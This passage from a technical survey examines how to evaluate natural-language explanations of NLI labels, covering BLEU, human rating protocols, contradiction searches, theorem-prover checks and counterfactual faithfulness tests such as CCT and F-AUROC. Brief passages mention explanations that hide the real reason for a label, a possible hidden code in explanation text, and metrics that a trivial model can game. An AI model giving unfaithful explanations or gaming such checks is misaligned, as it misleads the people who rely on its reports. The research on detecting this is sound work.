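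The models did respond to the content of the explanations. When Dhaini and colleagues swapped human explanations between e-SNLI examples, accuracy was about 11 points lower than with matching explanations.

General-purpose models can also write fluent explanations without any examples. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) collected such explanations for e-SNLI from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They scored the explanations with TIGERScore, a language model trained to find errors, which subtracts 0.5 to 5 points for each error.

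The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 7 billion parameters, scored −0.13 on average. Each detected error deducts at least half a point, so that average means at most about one detected error in every four explanations. The 72-billion-parameter version scored worse, at −0.47. In Llama 3, the large model scored better than the small one, at −0.16 compared with −0.37.

It is unclear how far to trust such scores. Wang and colleagues also had 48 people rate some of the Qwen2.5 explanations for trustworthiness and coherence, and asked language models to rate the same ones. The language models mostly agreed with each other, but their ratings had no significant correlation with people's. The human ratings have limits too, because an explanation can seem trustworthy and coherent but still be wrong.

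There is therefore little evidence from 2026 on how often these explanations are correct. Dhaini and colleagues measured labels, and Wang and colleagues measured detected errors and impressions. Both used models much weaker than the best now available, and the best models may write much better explanations of NLI pairs.

### Prompts for the stick pair, and common faults

A label-first prompt for the stick pair could look like this, following the layout that Siegel and colleagues used:

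```
Given the text, is the claim true (entailment), false
(contradiction) or possibly true (neutral)? Give the label,
then explain it in one sentence.

Text: A dog is running.
Claim: An animal is running.
Label: entailment
Explanation: Every dog is an animal.

Text: An adult dressed in black holds a stick.
Claim: An adult is walking away, empty-handed.
Label:
```

The explanation-first prompt swaps two lines in the example and ends differently:

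```
Given the text, is the claim true (entailment), false
(contradiction) or possibly true (neutral)? Explain in one
sentence, then give the label.

Text: A dog is running.
Claim: An animal is running.
Explanation: Every dog is an animal.
Label: entailment

Text: An adult dressed in black holds a stick.
Claim: An adult is walking away, empty-handed.
Explanation:
```

A real prompt would include examples of all three labels. The instructions can also specify what the explanation should contain, such as the fact that connects the two sentences.

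Four faults are common in the output. The stick-pair versions below are invented, and the others come from the 2018 networks and Llama-2 70B.

| Fault | In the stick pair | In a real system |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template | "An adult can't hold a stick and be empty-handed at the same time." | "Two men at a table having drinks means two people are drinking." (Llama-2) |
| Copying the input | "An adult dressed in black holds a stick." | For a bald person standing in front of a brick wall, the explanation was the premise itself. (Llama-2) |
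| Giving one reason of several | "An adult is a person," if the hypothesis were "A person has something in their hand." | For three men in hoods posing for a picture, the explanation was only that the men are people. (2018 network) |
| Arguing for a wrong label | "The adult could put the stick down before walking away," with the label neutral. | "A man wearing something does not imply that he is wearing blue." (Llama-2) |

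The last fault is the hardest to notice because the explanation can be true. In the Llama-2 example, the premise is that a man is wearing blue and the hypothesis is that he is wearing something, so the right label is entailment. The model predicted neutral and generated a sound explanation of why the hypothesis doesn't entail the premise, but the task is to judge whether the premise entails the hypothesis. A reader who checked only whether the explanation was true and matched the label would accept it.

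Some of these faults may come from the examples in the prompt. One prompt that Siegel and colleagues print includes the human-written explanation "the dog is not students outside and the dog is inside." By Camburu and colleagues' count, about one in ten e-SNLI explanations is wrong, so a random set of 20 will contain about two bad ones. A developer can easily check 20 examples by hand.

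## Checking that the explanation is correct and complete

An explanation is correct if its statements are true and support the label, and complete if it includes every step the label depends on. A system can write thousands of explanations, too many for people to read, so developers have looked for automatic checks. The easiest is to compare each explanation with one that a person wrote for the same pair of sentences.

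### Comparison with human-written sentences

BLEU, the most common score for such comparisons, counts shared word sequences. Let p₁ be the share of the explanation's words that also occur in the human sentence, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ the same share for runs of two, three and four words. If the explanation has c words and the human sentence has r, then:

BLEU = 100 · min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) · (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4)

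The middle factor penalises explanations that are shorter than the human sentence. Suppose a person explained the stick pair with "A person holding a stick is not empty-handed", and a model wrote "A person holding a stick is empty-handed." All seven of the model's words match, as do five of its six two-word runs, four of its five three-word runs and three of its four four-word runs. This false sentence scores about 73. "They have something in their hand" is true and explains the label, but it scores zero because it shares no words with the human sentence.

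The BLEU scores on e-SNLI were just as misleading. The label-first network of Camburu and colleagues scored almost as high as people did, although most of its explanations were wrong. Their best explanation-first network scored 27.58, well above the human figure of 22.51, even though more than a third of its explanations were wrong. BLEU ranked their three networks in the same order as hand grading did, so it may help in comparing similar systems, but a developer can't use it to check whether an explanation is right.

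BLEURT, a newer score, comes from a network trained to imitate human ratings of text. Schuff and colleagues calculated BLEU and BLEURT for the seven models in their rating study. The large T5 model beat the network with added COMET facts by 10.17 points on BLEU and 0.31 on BLEURT, the widest gaps in the study, but the crowd workers' ratings of the two did not differ significantly. Ratings of the explanations' correctness differed significantly only between an ensemble with a BLEU score of 27.09 and two networks with BLEU scores of about 19.7.

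A study of this size could have missed moderate differences, so it doesn't show that the models were equally good. The human explanations also ranked in the lower half on all four of the study's questions. Either the ratings were noisy or many of the human explanations were poor. If they were poor, any score that uses them as the standard would be unreliable.

Two explanations of the same label can differ widely in quality, as one of the study's sentence pairs shows. In the premise, a man plays the accordion while happy people pass by, and in the hypothesis he performs a mime act while angry people glare at him. GPT-2's explanation was "Happy people are not angry people", which is reasonable if both sentences describe the same people. Another network wrote that people can't be "playing and angry at the same time", which is false.

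### Asking people to rate explanations

Human ratings are still necessary, and how people give them matters. A workable procedure looks like this:

1. **Choose about 100 pairs that the system has not trained on.** They should cover all three labels and need different amounts of background knowledge. Schuff and colleagues had two annotators grade 250 pairs for this, and drew 50 pairs from each of two levels.
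2. **Mix in human explanations and some deliberately false ones, without identifying them.** The human explanations provide a comparison, and the false ones reveal whether raters notice errors.
3. **Ask separate questions.** Is every statement true, given the premise? Do the statements support the label rather than one of the other two? Is a necessary step missing?
4. **Offer more than yes and no.** Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, used "no", "weak no", "weak yes" and "yes", worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Two raters who answer "yes" and one who answers "weak no" give an average of 0.78.
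5. **Get three to five ratings per explanation and discard careless ones.** Schuff and colleagues dropped responses that took less than five minutes, which were 31% of the total.
6. **Count an explanation as correct only if the label is correct too.** Otherwise a good argument for a wrong label counts as a success.

The analysis should allow for lenient raters and difficult pairs. For yes-or-no answers, Schuff and colleagues fitted a model of this form:

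log [P(yes) / P(no)] = system + knowledge level + rater + pair

The model estimates each term on the right from the data. Without the rater term, someone who says yes to nearly everything would raise the scores of the systems they rated.

### Searching for contradictions

Some errors are easiest to spot by comparing a model's explanations with each other. If it writes "Snowboarding is done outside" for one pair and "Snowboarding is not done outside" for another, one of the statements must be false. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, built an automatic search for such contradictions. It keeps the premise and looks for a new hypothesis that makes the model contradict itself:

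1. Train a reverse network, which takes a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis that could have led to that explanation.
2. Take one of the model's explanations and turn it into statements that contradict it, either by deleting "not" or by moving its phrases into a template for another label. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep."
3. Give the reverse network the premise and each contradictory statement, and collect the hypotheses it writes.
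4. Run the original model on the premise with each new hypothesis, and check whether its explanation exactly matches one of the contradictory statements.

In one test, the explanation-first network with attention from the e-SNLI paper gave contradictory explanations for the same premise, which describes a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the network wrote that snowboarding is done outside and predicted entailment. For "The guy is outside", it wrote that snowboarding is not done outside and predicted contradiction.

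Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 540 distinct contradictions. The authors checked 100 of them by hand and judged the new hypothesis realistic in 82%, which suggests about 443 realistic contradictions, or 4.51% of the test set. The real rate is probably higher, because the search counts only exact matches. The authors also looked for contradictions by hand in three separate attempts and found none, so a developer who has never noticed a model contradicting itself has little reason to think it is consistent.

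Jang and colleagues made the search faster and more general. They replaced the templates with edits that add or remove "not", swap an adjective or adverb for its opposite, or swap the last noun for an unrelated one, using ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts. On a small T5 model, their search found contradictory explanations for 12.88% of test pairs in 40 minutes, while the older search found them for 2.19% in ten days. For example, the model wrote both that a dirt bike is a motorbike and that it is not. Adding relevant ConceptNet facts to the input reduced the rate only slightly, to 11.45%.

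They also report that better-rated explanations are not necessarily more consistent, because on common-sense questions T5 had better ratings than another model but contradicted itself more often. On e-SNLI, however, NILE had slightly better ratings than T5 (0.80 and 0.76) and a much lower rate of contradictions (3.13%).

A contradiction between two explanations doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether either misdescribes how the model decided. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers questions about a picture. It might detect a dog when asked one question and miss it when asked another, and both explanations would then match what it had detected. The search for contradictions also misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

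### Turning an explanation into a proof

A theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows logically from a set of statements, can test whether an explanation is complete. It uses only the statements it is given, so it can't fill a gap in the explanation with common sense as a person would.

*Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) presents Explanation-Refiner, a system that combines a language model with the theorem prover Isabelle. In one example, the premise is "A smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background", the hypothesis is "A woman is playing an instrument", and the explanation is "A violin is an instrument."

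The language model first translates the three sentences into logic. It treats the playing as an event, e, with an agent who plays and a patient, the thing played. In slightly simplified notation, with w for the woman, v for the violin and b for the background, the result is:

| Sentence | Translation |
|---|---|
| Premise | woman(w), smiling(w), violin(v), background(b), turquoise(b), in-front-of(w, b), playing(e), agent(e, w), patient(e, v) |
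| Explanation | For every x, if violin(x) then instrument(x) |
| Hypothesis | There are some x, y and z with woman(x), instrument(y), playing(z), agent(z, x), patient(z, y) |

The premise becomes an assumption, the explanation becomes an axiom, which is a statement that the prover accepts without proof, and the hypothesis becomes the goal. The proof then runs as follows:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
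|---|---|---|
| 1 | woman(w), violin(v), playing(e), agent(e, w), patient(e, v) | These are parts of the premise. The smile and the background play no role. |
| 2 | If violin(v) then instrument(v) | The explanation holds for everything, so it holds for v. |
| 3 | instrument(v) | This follows from violin(v) in line 1 and from line 2. |
| 4 | woman(w), instrument(v), playing(e), agent(e, w), patient(e, v) | This combines lines 1 and 3. |
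| 5 | The hypothesis | Line 4 supplies an example, with w as x, v as y and e as z. |

Without the explanation, the proof stops after line 1 because "violin" and "instrument" are just two names in Isabelle, and nothing in the premise connects them. The failure shows that the proof needs a statement that violin(v) implies instrument(v).

Explanation-Refiner uses such failures to repair explanations:

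1. The language model translates the sentences. Isabelle reports any errors in the notation, and the language model gets up to three attempts to fix them.
2. The language model outlines an argument in ordinary words, then writes it as a formal proof.
3. Isabelle checks the proof. If every step holds, the system accepts the explanation as valid.
4. If a step fails, the language model receives that step and the error message. It drops unused statements, rewrites the explanation and starts again, for at most ten rounds.

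In another e-SNLI pair, a woman in a wicker chair peruses a photo album, and the hypothesis is "There is a lady with a book." The explanation changed like this:

| Round | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The lady is looking through a photo album, which is a type of book. | Fails |
| First repair | A woman can be called a lady. A photo album is a type of book. | Fails |
| Second repair | The same two sentences, plus: if a woman is perusing a photo album, she is with a book. | Valid |

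The last addition connects "peruses" in the premise to "with" in the hypothesis. Isabelle needs it, but few readers would. A developer may want to keep the full version for checking and show people a shorter one.

### How often the repairs succeed

Quan and colleagues tested the system on 300 items from three datasets, starting with human-written explanations. With GPT-4 as the language model, the share of valid explanations on e-SNLI rose from 36% to 84%. On the other two datasets, which contain science questions that often need several sentences of explanation, the share rose from 12% to 55% and from 2% to 37%. People who checked the repaired e-SNLI explanations found none that were false or merely repeated the pair.

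A successor from 2025, Faithful-Refiner, makes several changes. The language model works out the grammar of each sentence before translating it, and automatic provers look for a proof before the language model tries to write one. If they fail, it sketches a proof in small steps, so that the error message points to a specific gap. Quan and colleagues compared the two systems on 100 e-SNLI items with the same language models:

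| System | Language model | Valid at first | Valid after repair | Average model calls per repaired explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner | GPT-4o | 31% | 71% | 32.34 |
| Faithful-Refiner | GPT-4o | 39% | 89% | 10.24 |
| Explanation-Refiner | DeepSeek-V3 | 25% | 69% | 27.74 |
| Faithful-Refiner | DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 95% | 9.52 |

The human explanations were the same in every row, so the differences in the "valid at first" figures must come from the translations and the proofs. The figures therefore don't measure how good the explanations were. The 2024 experiments showed the same effect more clearly. The system repaired 7% of the e-SNLI explanations when it used Llama2-70b for every step, and 65% when GPT-4 replaced it for the translation.

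A failed proof can therefore mean that the explanation has a gap, that the translation is poor or that the language model couldn't find the proof. One pair from the 2024 paper involves the last two problems. In the premise, a bartender is "dressed in all black", and the hypothesis is "A person in black". The original explanation, "A bartender, who is a person, is wearing black", became the logical statement that some bartender is a person, is black and is wearing something. In this translation the hypothesis follows from the explanation alone, yet the system rejected the explanation because the language model's proof didn't work.

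The next version used the rule that a person wearing black is in black, and it failed because the premise has "dressed in" rather than "wearing". Changing "wearing" to "dressed in" in the explanation made the proof succeed, which fixed a mismatch in wording without adding any knowledge.

### Checking the translation

A successful proof can also be misleading, because Isabelle checks only the formulas, not the sentences they were translated from. If the translation is wrong, the proof doesn't apply to the original sentences. Papers on this problem call an accurate translation "faithful", which is different from an explanation being faithful to the model that chose the label.

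To measure accuracy, Quan and colleagues turned the formulas back into English with fixed rules and compared the result with the original sentence. The average similarity on e-SNLI was 0.79 for Faithful-Refiner and 0.67 for its predecessor. But a sentence and its reversal can also get a high similarity score, as with the dogs and animals earlier.

Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, split the question into four parts:

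- Does every symbol stand for something in the source?
- Does every formula mean the same as its sentence?
- Does every claim in the source have a formula?
- Does the conclusion follow from the stated steps?

A language model answers these questions, the prover checks the notation, and a second language model revises whatever fails, up to five times. On the same 100 e-SNLI items, the prover accepted 99.7% of the final versions. The language model that wrote the translations and revisions also judged the final versions, and it rated only 63.3% as accurate too.

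Even that figure is probably too high. On e-SNLI, this judge rejected 16.4% of the translations that humans labeled accurate and accepted 39.2% of those they labeled inaccurate. If those error rates held for the final versions, the true share of accurate translations, t, would satisfy 0.633 = 0.836t + 0.392(1 − t), which gives about 54%. This is a rough estimate because the error rates come from only 25 items.

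Xu and colleagues also had people label the translations of 25 e-SNLI items before and after revision. Eleven were correct before and thirteen after, because the revisions fixed four and broke two. Six of the eleven correct first drafts had failed at least one of the automatic checks, which exposed them to unnecessary revision.

In one of the broken cases, a revision added the premise that someone was human, and the judge missed the addition. It is a harmless guess about the scene, but it gives the prover a fact that neither the original premise nor the explanation supplied, so an incomplete explanation can pass as complete.

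Researchers who translate mathematics into logic face the same problem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes formal statements that are well formed and provable but do not mean what the original meant. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) argues for judging translations phrase by phrase, which would show developers where a translation went wrong. It provides 460 items with 4,982 links between phrases and formulas for testing this approach.

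*FaithformBench* (2026) adds that an accurate translation of an invalid argument must itself be invalid. If the translator corrects a bad explanation, the check misses the error. A system that keeps revising until it finds a proof may encourage such corrections.

### False axioms, contradictions and neutral pairs

Even with a perfect translation, a proof doesn't show that an explanation is true. "Everything is an instrument" would prove the violin hypothesis as easily as "A violin is an instrument" does. Faithful-Refiner has a language model look for such overbroad claims. When Quan and colleagues removed this check from the version with DeepSeek-V3, the share of valid explanations on e-SNLI rose slightly, from 95% to 96%. But errors of this kind, which don't make a proof fail, rose by six percentage points to 16% in a hand-checked sample.

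Contradictory axioms are more dangerous, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose an explanation states both that every violin is an instrument and that no violin is an instrument. Together with the premise, it implies that v is an instrument and that v is not, which is enough to prove any hypothesis, including "The woman is asleep."

To detect conflicting assumptions, Faithful-Refiner replaces the hypothesis with "False", a statement that can never hold, and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions conflict. The premise is one of these assumptions, so the test can also catch an explanation that contradicts it, such as "Women never play the violin." A failed attempt suggests that the assumptions are consistent but doesn't prove it, because the prover may have missed a contradiction.

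The same idea gives a test for pairs whose label is contradiction. The explanation should conflict with the hypothesis without conflicting with the premise. If p is the premise, E the explanation, h the hypothesis and ⊢ means "proves", the two conditions are:

p ∪ E ⊬ False, and p ∪ E ∪ {h} ⊢ False

For the stick pair, "Someone holding a stick is not empty-handed" meets both conditions if the premise and hypothesis describe the same adult at the same moment. "Adults never hold sticks" fails the first condition because it contradicts the premise.

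Many good explanations state tendencies rather than strict rules. One annotator explained the sweatshirt pair by saying that people do not usually wear a sweatshirt and a tank top together. If the translation keeps "usually", it proves nothing about this particular person. Replacing "usually" with "never" makes the label provable, but only from a false axiom. Such explanations were the most common type in the *LITEX* sample, so this problem will arise often.

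The method works worst on neutral pairs, because a failed search for a proof doesn't show that no proof exists. A better approach is to describe two situations that fit the premise, one where the hypothesis is true and one where it is false. For example, the man playing guitar on a stage might be paying for college, or he might be playing for fun.

But which situations are possible depends on the system's background knowledge. With no axioms, even the violin pair would be neutral, because nothing would rule out a violin that isn't an instrument. Also, the usual explanation of a neutral label, such as "It does not say anything about there being a lake", is a statement about the premise, not a fact about the scene that a prover could use as an axiom.

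### Formal proofs in place of sentences

The systems above use a proof to test an explanation that is still a sentence. Abzianidze (2023), in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, proposes using the proof itself as the explanation. He argues that people can word an explanation in too many ways for automatic scoring to work, whereas a proof has a fixed structure that software can compare with a reference.

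His proofs use the tableau method, which tries to imagine a situation where the label would be wrong and shows that every attempt fails. In his example, "Many birds hover high" contradicts "Few birds fly":

1. Suppose both sentences are true.
2. Either something hovers high without flying, or everything that hovers high also flies.
3. The first is impossible, because hovering is a kind of flying.
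4. In the second case, many birds fly, which conflicts with "Few birds fly."
5. No possible situation remains, so the sentences contradict each other.

An ordinary explanation might be "Hovering is flying, and many is not few." It is much shorter and includes the same two facts about words, but it leaves the reader to combine them. In the simplest of the four tasks that Abzianidze proposes, a system only has to list those facts. A system that found one of the two and added nothing false would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 67%, and these scores can be calculated without human raters. In the most demanding task, a system has to produce the whole proof.

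The proofs would come from LangPro, a theorem prover that works with phrases close to ordinary English. On SICK, an NLI dataset with fairly simple sentences, it labels 84% of pairs correctly, and 94% of the entailments and contradictions it proves match the human labels. Abzianidze expects proofs for at least 20,000 pairs, but the datasets total more than a million pairs, so the proofs could cover as few as 2% of them. The method doesn't yet handle neutral pairs, counting, comparisons, or conclusions that are likely rather than certain.

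Abzianidze would also let LangPro's answers override human labels in many cases where the two disagree, after an expert has checked those cases. This suits a test of logic better than it suits SNLI, whose labels follow a sensible reader's judgement rather than strict logic. He considers tableau proofs easy to read but reports no test of this with readers. A fact-checker would probably find a sentence more practical, backed by a proof where one is available.

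### A valid explanation can replace the real reason

LangPro chooses its label by finding a proof, which gives its proofs a clear advantage over any sentence from a neural network. In Explanation-Refiner and Faithful-Refiner, the label is fixed from the start, and the language model rewrites the explanation until a proof succeeds. Neither method checks how any model reached the label.

The repairs could even make an explanation less faithful. If the explanation from the model that relies on "empty-handed" alone accurately described this shortcut, the proof would fail. The system would then replace that explanation with a valid argument about holding things, and the developer would lose the only sign of the shortcut.

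## Testing whether the explanation states what drove the decision

To find out what drove a model's label, researchers change the model's input or examine its internal workings, then compare what they learn with the explanation.

Siegel and colleagues distinguish explanatory from causal faithfulness, and the two need different tests. Tests of explanatory faithfulness check whether the explanation reports what influenced the label, while tests of causal faithfulness check whether the label depends on the explanation's text.

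Tests of causal faithfulness change the explanation before the model gives its label. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, added a mistake to it, reworded it or replaced it with dots. If the label stays the same without the reasoning, the reasoning wasn't necessary for that label. Kumar and Talukdar's swap test on NILE was similar.

A model can pass such a test even if its explanations mislead readers. Siegel and colleagues point out that the model might use words differently from people, or that the words might even carry a hidden code, so that the label depends on the text but not on what a person would take it to mean. A model can also fail the test when its explanations accurately describe its reasons. "A dog is running" so obviously entails "An animal is running" that a capable model would probably choose the right label with any explanation or none. Parcalabescu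 and Frank (2023) make a similar objection to the tests by Lanham and colleagues, which assume that the model needs its written reasoning, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*.

Most tests on NLI address explanatory faithfulness, and they work with either order.

### The counterfactual test

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced the counterfactual test, which works like this:

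1. Run the model on a pair and record its label.
2. Insert a word or short phrase into the premise or the hypothesis.
3. Run the model again and record the new label and the new explanation.
4. If the label has not changed, the test gives no verdict.
5. If the label has changed, look for the inserted text in the new explanation. If it is missing, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

The insertion is the only difference between the two inputs, so it must have contributed to the change.

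*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* reports a case from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In the premise, an older man sweeps the ground while another person enters a building, and the hypothesis is "An older man is outdoors". The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%, and its explanation was that the man could be sweeping inside a building. Changing "the building" to "the greyish building" led the model to give "entailment" a probability of 93.8%, and its new explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. But the man was sweeping the ground in the original premise too, and the new explanation does not mention "greyish", the only word added.

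Entailment is the correct label for the original pair and the new explanation sounds reasonable, so a check of accuracy or plausibility would probably have missed the problem.

Atanasova and colleagues used two methods to find insertions that change the label. The first inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. The second used an editor, a language model that suggests insertions. They hid short stretches of text in ordinary pairs and trained the editor to fill the gaps, given the label the NLI model had predicted. Then they gave it a different label so that it would suggest text likely to produce that label. Each method tried four random positions in a pair, with four candidates for each.

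They tested four versions of T5-base, a fairly small language model. In two versions, one network produced both the label and the explanation. In the other two, one network wrote the explanation and another chose the label after reading the pair and the explanation. The results on e-SNLI combine both kinds of insertion:

| Version | Pairs with a label-changing insertion | Share of those with the insertion unmentioned | Share of all pairs |
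|---|---|---|---|
| One network, explanation written without the label | 65.0% | 53.3% | 34.6% |
| One network, explanation written for a label | 63.8% | 48.6% | 31.1% |
| Two networks, explanation written without the label | 61.2% | 58.3% | 35.6% |
| Two networks, explanation written for a label | 67.3% | 55.0% | 37.0% |

When inserted text changed the label, the explanation left that text out about half the time. Giving the labelling network the explanation as input did not help. In one failure, the premise was about two women at a bar and the hypothesis was "Three women are at a bar." Adding "together" to the hypothesis changed the label from contradiction to entailment, and the explanation became "Two women are three women."

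The last column counts a pair if any of up to 32 insertions exposed a failure, so a longer search would probably raise the figure. When no insertion changes the label, the test provides no information about the explanation. The column therefore doesn't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful.

An explanation that omits the inserted word may still state what drove the decision. It could paraphrase the word, but one of the researchers checked 800 cases by hand and found no paraphrases. The insertion could also make the model rely on a different part of the text, which the explanation then correctly cites. For example, "greyish" may have led the model to treat the building as seen from the street, and therefore the sweeping as outdoor work. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that such cases are rare, and argue that the explanation should mention the inserted word anyway, because adding it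 changed the label.

### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

Atanasova and colleagues also tested whether the reasons in an explanation are enough to produce the label. Their test adapts the idea behind sufficiency scores, which were made for highlights, to full sentences by using the templates that most e-SNLI explanations follow.

In one pair, the premise is that people stand talking outside a building, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going in to work. The model predicted neutral and generated the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The test makes a new pair from the two parts of this template, with "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis. The model labelled the new pair an entailment, so its stated reason did not lead to its original label.

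The method could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the test pairs, because each part had to be a sentence with a subject and a verb. Failures make up 7.7% to 9.7% of all test pairs in the results table, but up to 14% in the paper's text. If the table is right, 17% to 24% of the rebuilt pairs failed.

Some of these failures show only that the explanation argues for a different label. One model labelled a pair a contradiction but explained, "Just because people are riding bicycles does not mean they are friends." This argues for neutral, which is the label the rebuilt pair received. A reader could have noticed the mismatch without testing the model.

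The test can also miss a shortcut. The model that labels the stick pair a contradiction because of "empty-handed" alone might give an explanation that contrasts "a person holds a stick" with "the person is empty-handed". The rebuilt pair would still contain "empty-handed", so the model would label it a contradiction and the unfaithful explanation would pass.

### Why mentions of unimportant words matter

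Siegel and colleagues noticed that a model could get a perfect score on the counterfactual test by repeating the premise and hypothesis as its explanation. Such an explanation would include every inserted word without showing which words mattered. A good test therefore has to check whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones.

They also objected to counting only changes of label, because an insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% may count as influential while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not.

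Their alternative, the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), measures the effect of an insertion by how far the label probabilities move. If P(y) is the probability of label y before the insertion and Q(y) the probability after it, the impact is:

I = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The sum runs over the three labels. For "greyish", the probability of entailment rose by 93.6 percentage points and that of neutral fell by 93.7, so I is about 0.94. Let E be 1 if the new explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it does not. The score is the correlation between E and I over many insertions:

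CCT = Σ (Eᵢ − Ē)(Iᵢ − Ī) / √[Σ (Eᵢ − Ē)² · Σ (Iᵢ − Ī)²]

Ē and Ī are the averages. A score of 0 means that mentions are unrelated to impact, and a positive score means that explanations tend to mention the words that mattered more.

The CCT needs the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, by the same four researchers, therefore proposes the phi-CCT, which replaces I with D, a variable that is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it did not. This brings back the cut-off they had criticised, but borderline cases turned out to be rare. Across their experiments, the phi-CCT explained 92% of the variation in the CCT, while the original counterfactual test explained 9%.

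With only yes-or-no values, the correlation depends on four counts:

| | Word mentioned | Word not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Label changed | a | b |
| Label did not change | c | d |

The original counterfactual score is a / (a + b), which ignores the bottom row. The phi-CCT uses all four counts:

phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Suppose P insertions change the label and N do not. Let t be the share of the P insertions that the explanations mention, and f the share of the N insertions that they mention. Then a = tP, b = (1 − t)P, c = fN and d = (1 − f)N, and the numerator simplifies to PN(t − f). The score is positive only if explanations mention label-changing words at a higher rate than other words.

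The researchers also define a test as trivially "α-gameable" if a model can score α even though its mentions of words are statistically independent of the words' impact. They prove that the original test is 1-gameable, using a model that picks labels at random and repeats its input. On the CCT and phi-CCT, a model with this independence has an expected score of 0 in large samples.

### A worked example

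Suppose a developer makes 1,000 insertions and, for simplicity, that the same 100 change the label whether the model is told to be concise or thorough. When told to be concise, the model mentions the inserted word in 60 of those 100 cases and in 90 of the other 900. When told to be thorough, it mentions the word in 90 of the 100 and 360 of the 900.

| | Concise | Wordy | Repeats the whole input |
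|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions when the label changed | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Mentions when it did not | 90 of 900 | 360 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
| Counterfactual score | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| phi-CCT | 0.42 | 0.30 | no correlation |

For the concise explanations, the phi-CCT is:

(60 × 810 − 40 × 90) / √(100 × 900 × 150 × 850) = 45,000 / 107,121 ≈ 0.42

For the wordy ones, it is:

(90 × 540 − 10 × 360) / √(100 × 900 × 450 × 550) = 45,000 / 149,248 ≈ 0.30

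The two tests rank the styles in opposite orders. When explanations repeat everything, E never varies, so the formula gives zero divided by zero.

The score favors concise explanations because few insertions change the label. In both styles, the gap between t and f is 50 percentage points (60% against 10%, and 90% against 40%), and both would have scored 0.52 if half of the insertions had changed the label. With nine harmless insertions for every influential one, the wordy style's many unnecessary mentions greatly lower its score. That ratio depends mostly on which words the tester inserts, and it seems wrong for that choice to decide which style is more faithful.

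F-AUROC, the other new score in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, avoids this problem by using only t and f. The tester asks for explanations of several lengths and plots each result as a point, with f on the horizontal axis and t on the vertical axis. The concise explanations are at (0.1, 0.6) and the wordy ones at (0.4, 0.9). Two trivial strategies complete the line, because mentioning nothing gives (0, 0) and mentioning everything gives (1, 1). If some lengths do worse than a mixture of the others, the line passes above their points. F-AUROC is the area under the line:

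| From f = | To f = | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 × (0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 × (0.6 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.225 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 × (0.9 + 1) / 2 = 0.570 |
| Total | | 0.825 |

A model whose mentions are unrelated to impact would score about 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. Either style alone would give 0.75. The combined score is higher because the model can put the most important words in its short explanations and add less important ones in its longer explanations. A reader usually sees only one of these explanations, so the developer should also look at t and f for the length the system will use.

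### Scores for different models

Siegel and colleagues first applied the CCT in 2024, to the Llama-2 models whose label accuracy fell when they had to explain first. A language model filtered out the least natural insertions. On e-SNLI, explaining first lowered both faithfulness scores as well:

| Model | Order | Counterfactual score | CCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Label first | 67.5% | 0.245 |
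| Llama-2 7B | Explanation first | 56.5% | 0.141 |
| Llama-2 13B | Label first | 60.6% | 0.227 |
| Llama-2 13B | Explanation first | 54.5% | 0.189 |
| Llama-2 70B | Label first | 70.7% | 0.411 |
| Llama-2 70B | Explanation first | 62.8% | 0.304 |

Here the explanation written after the label better reflected what had influenced the label. But on ComVE, where the model must pick the sentence that violates common sense, explaining first gave a higher CCT at all three model sizes.

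A third dataset, ECQA, shows why the correlation is needed. On its common-sense questions, the models mentioned 68% to 76% of the inserted words that changed their answers, the best counterfactual scores of the three datasets. But the CCT was only 0.036 to 0.083. The explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not they affected the answer.

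*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) extends the comparison to 75 models from 13 families, including Qwen, Gemma, Gemini and GPT. The researchers made 20,000 insertions in each of the same three datasets. They tried both orders and, for the models trained to follow instructions, five length settings, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". They set the models to always output the likeliest next word, so random variation could not change a label.

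Larger models in a family generally scored higher, and all the scores rose with label accuracy. F-AUROC had the strongest relationship with accuracy. Larger versions of Qwen 2.5 mentioned more of the influential words at the same rate of unnecessary mentions, so explanation length alone did not account for their advantage.

Length did explain some other differences. On e-SNLI, models without instruction training had higher phi-CCT scores than those with it, because they imitated the short human explanations in their prompts and so mentioned fewer words of both kinds. At a given size, the two types of model often had a similar trade-off between t and f but were at different points along it.

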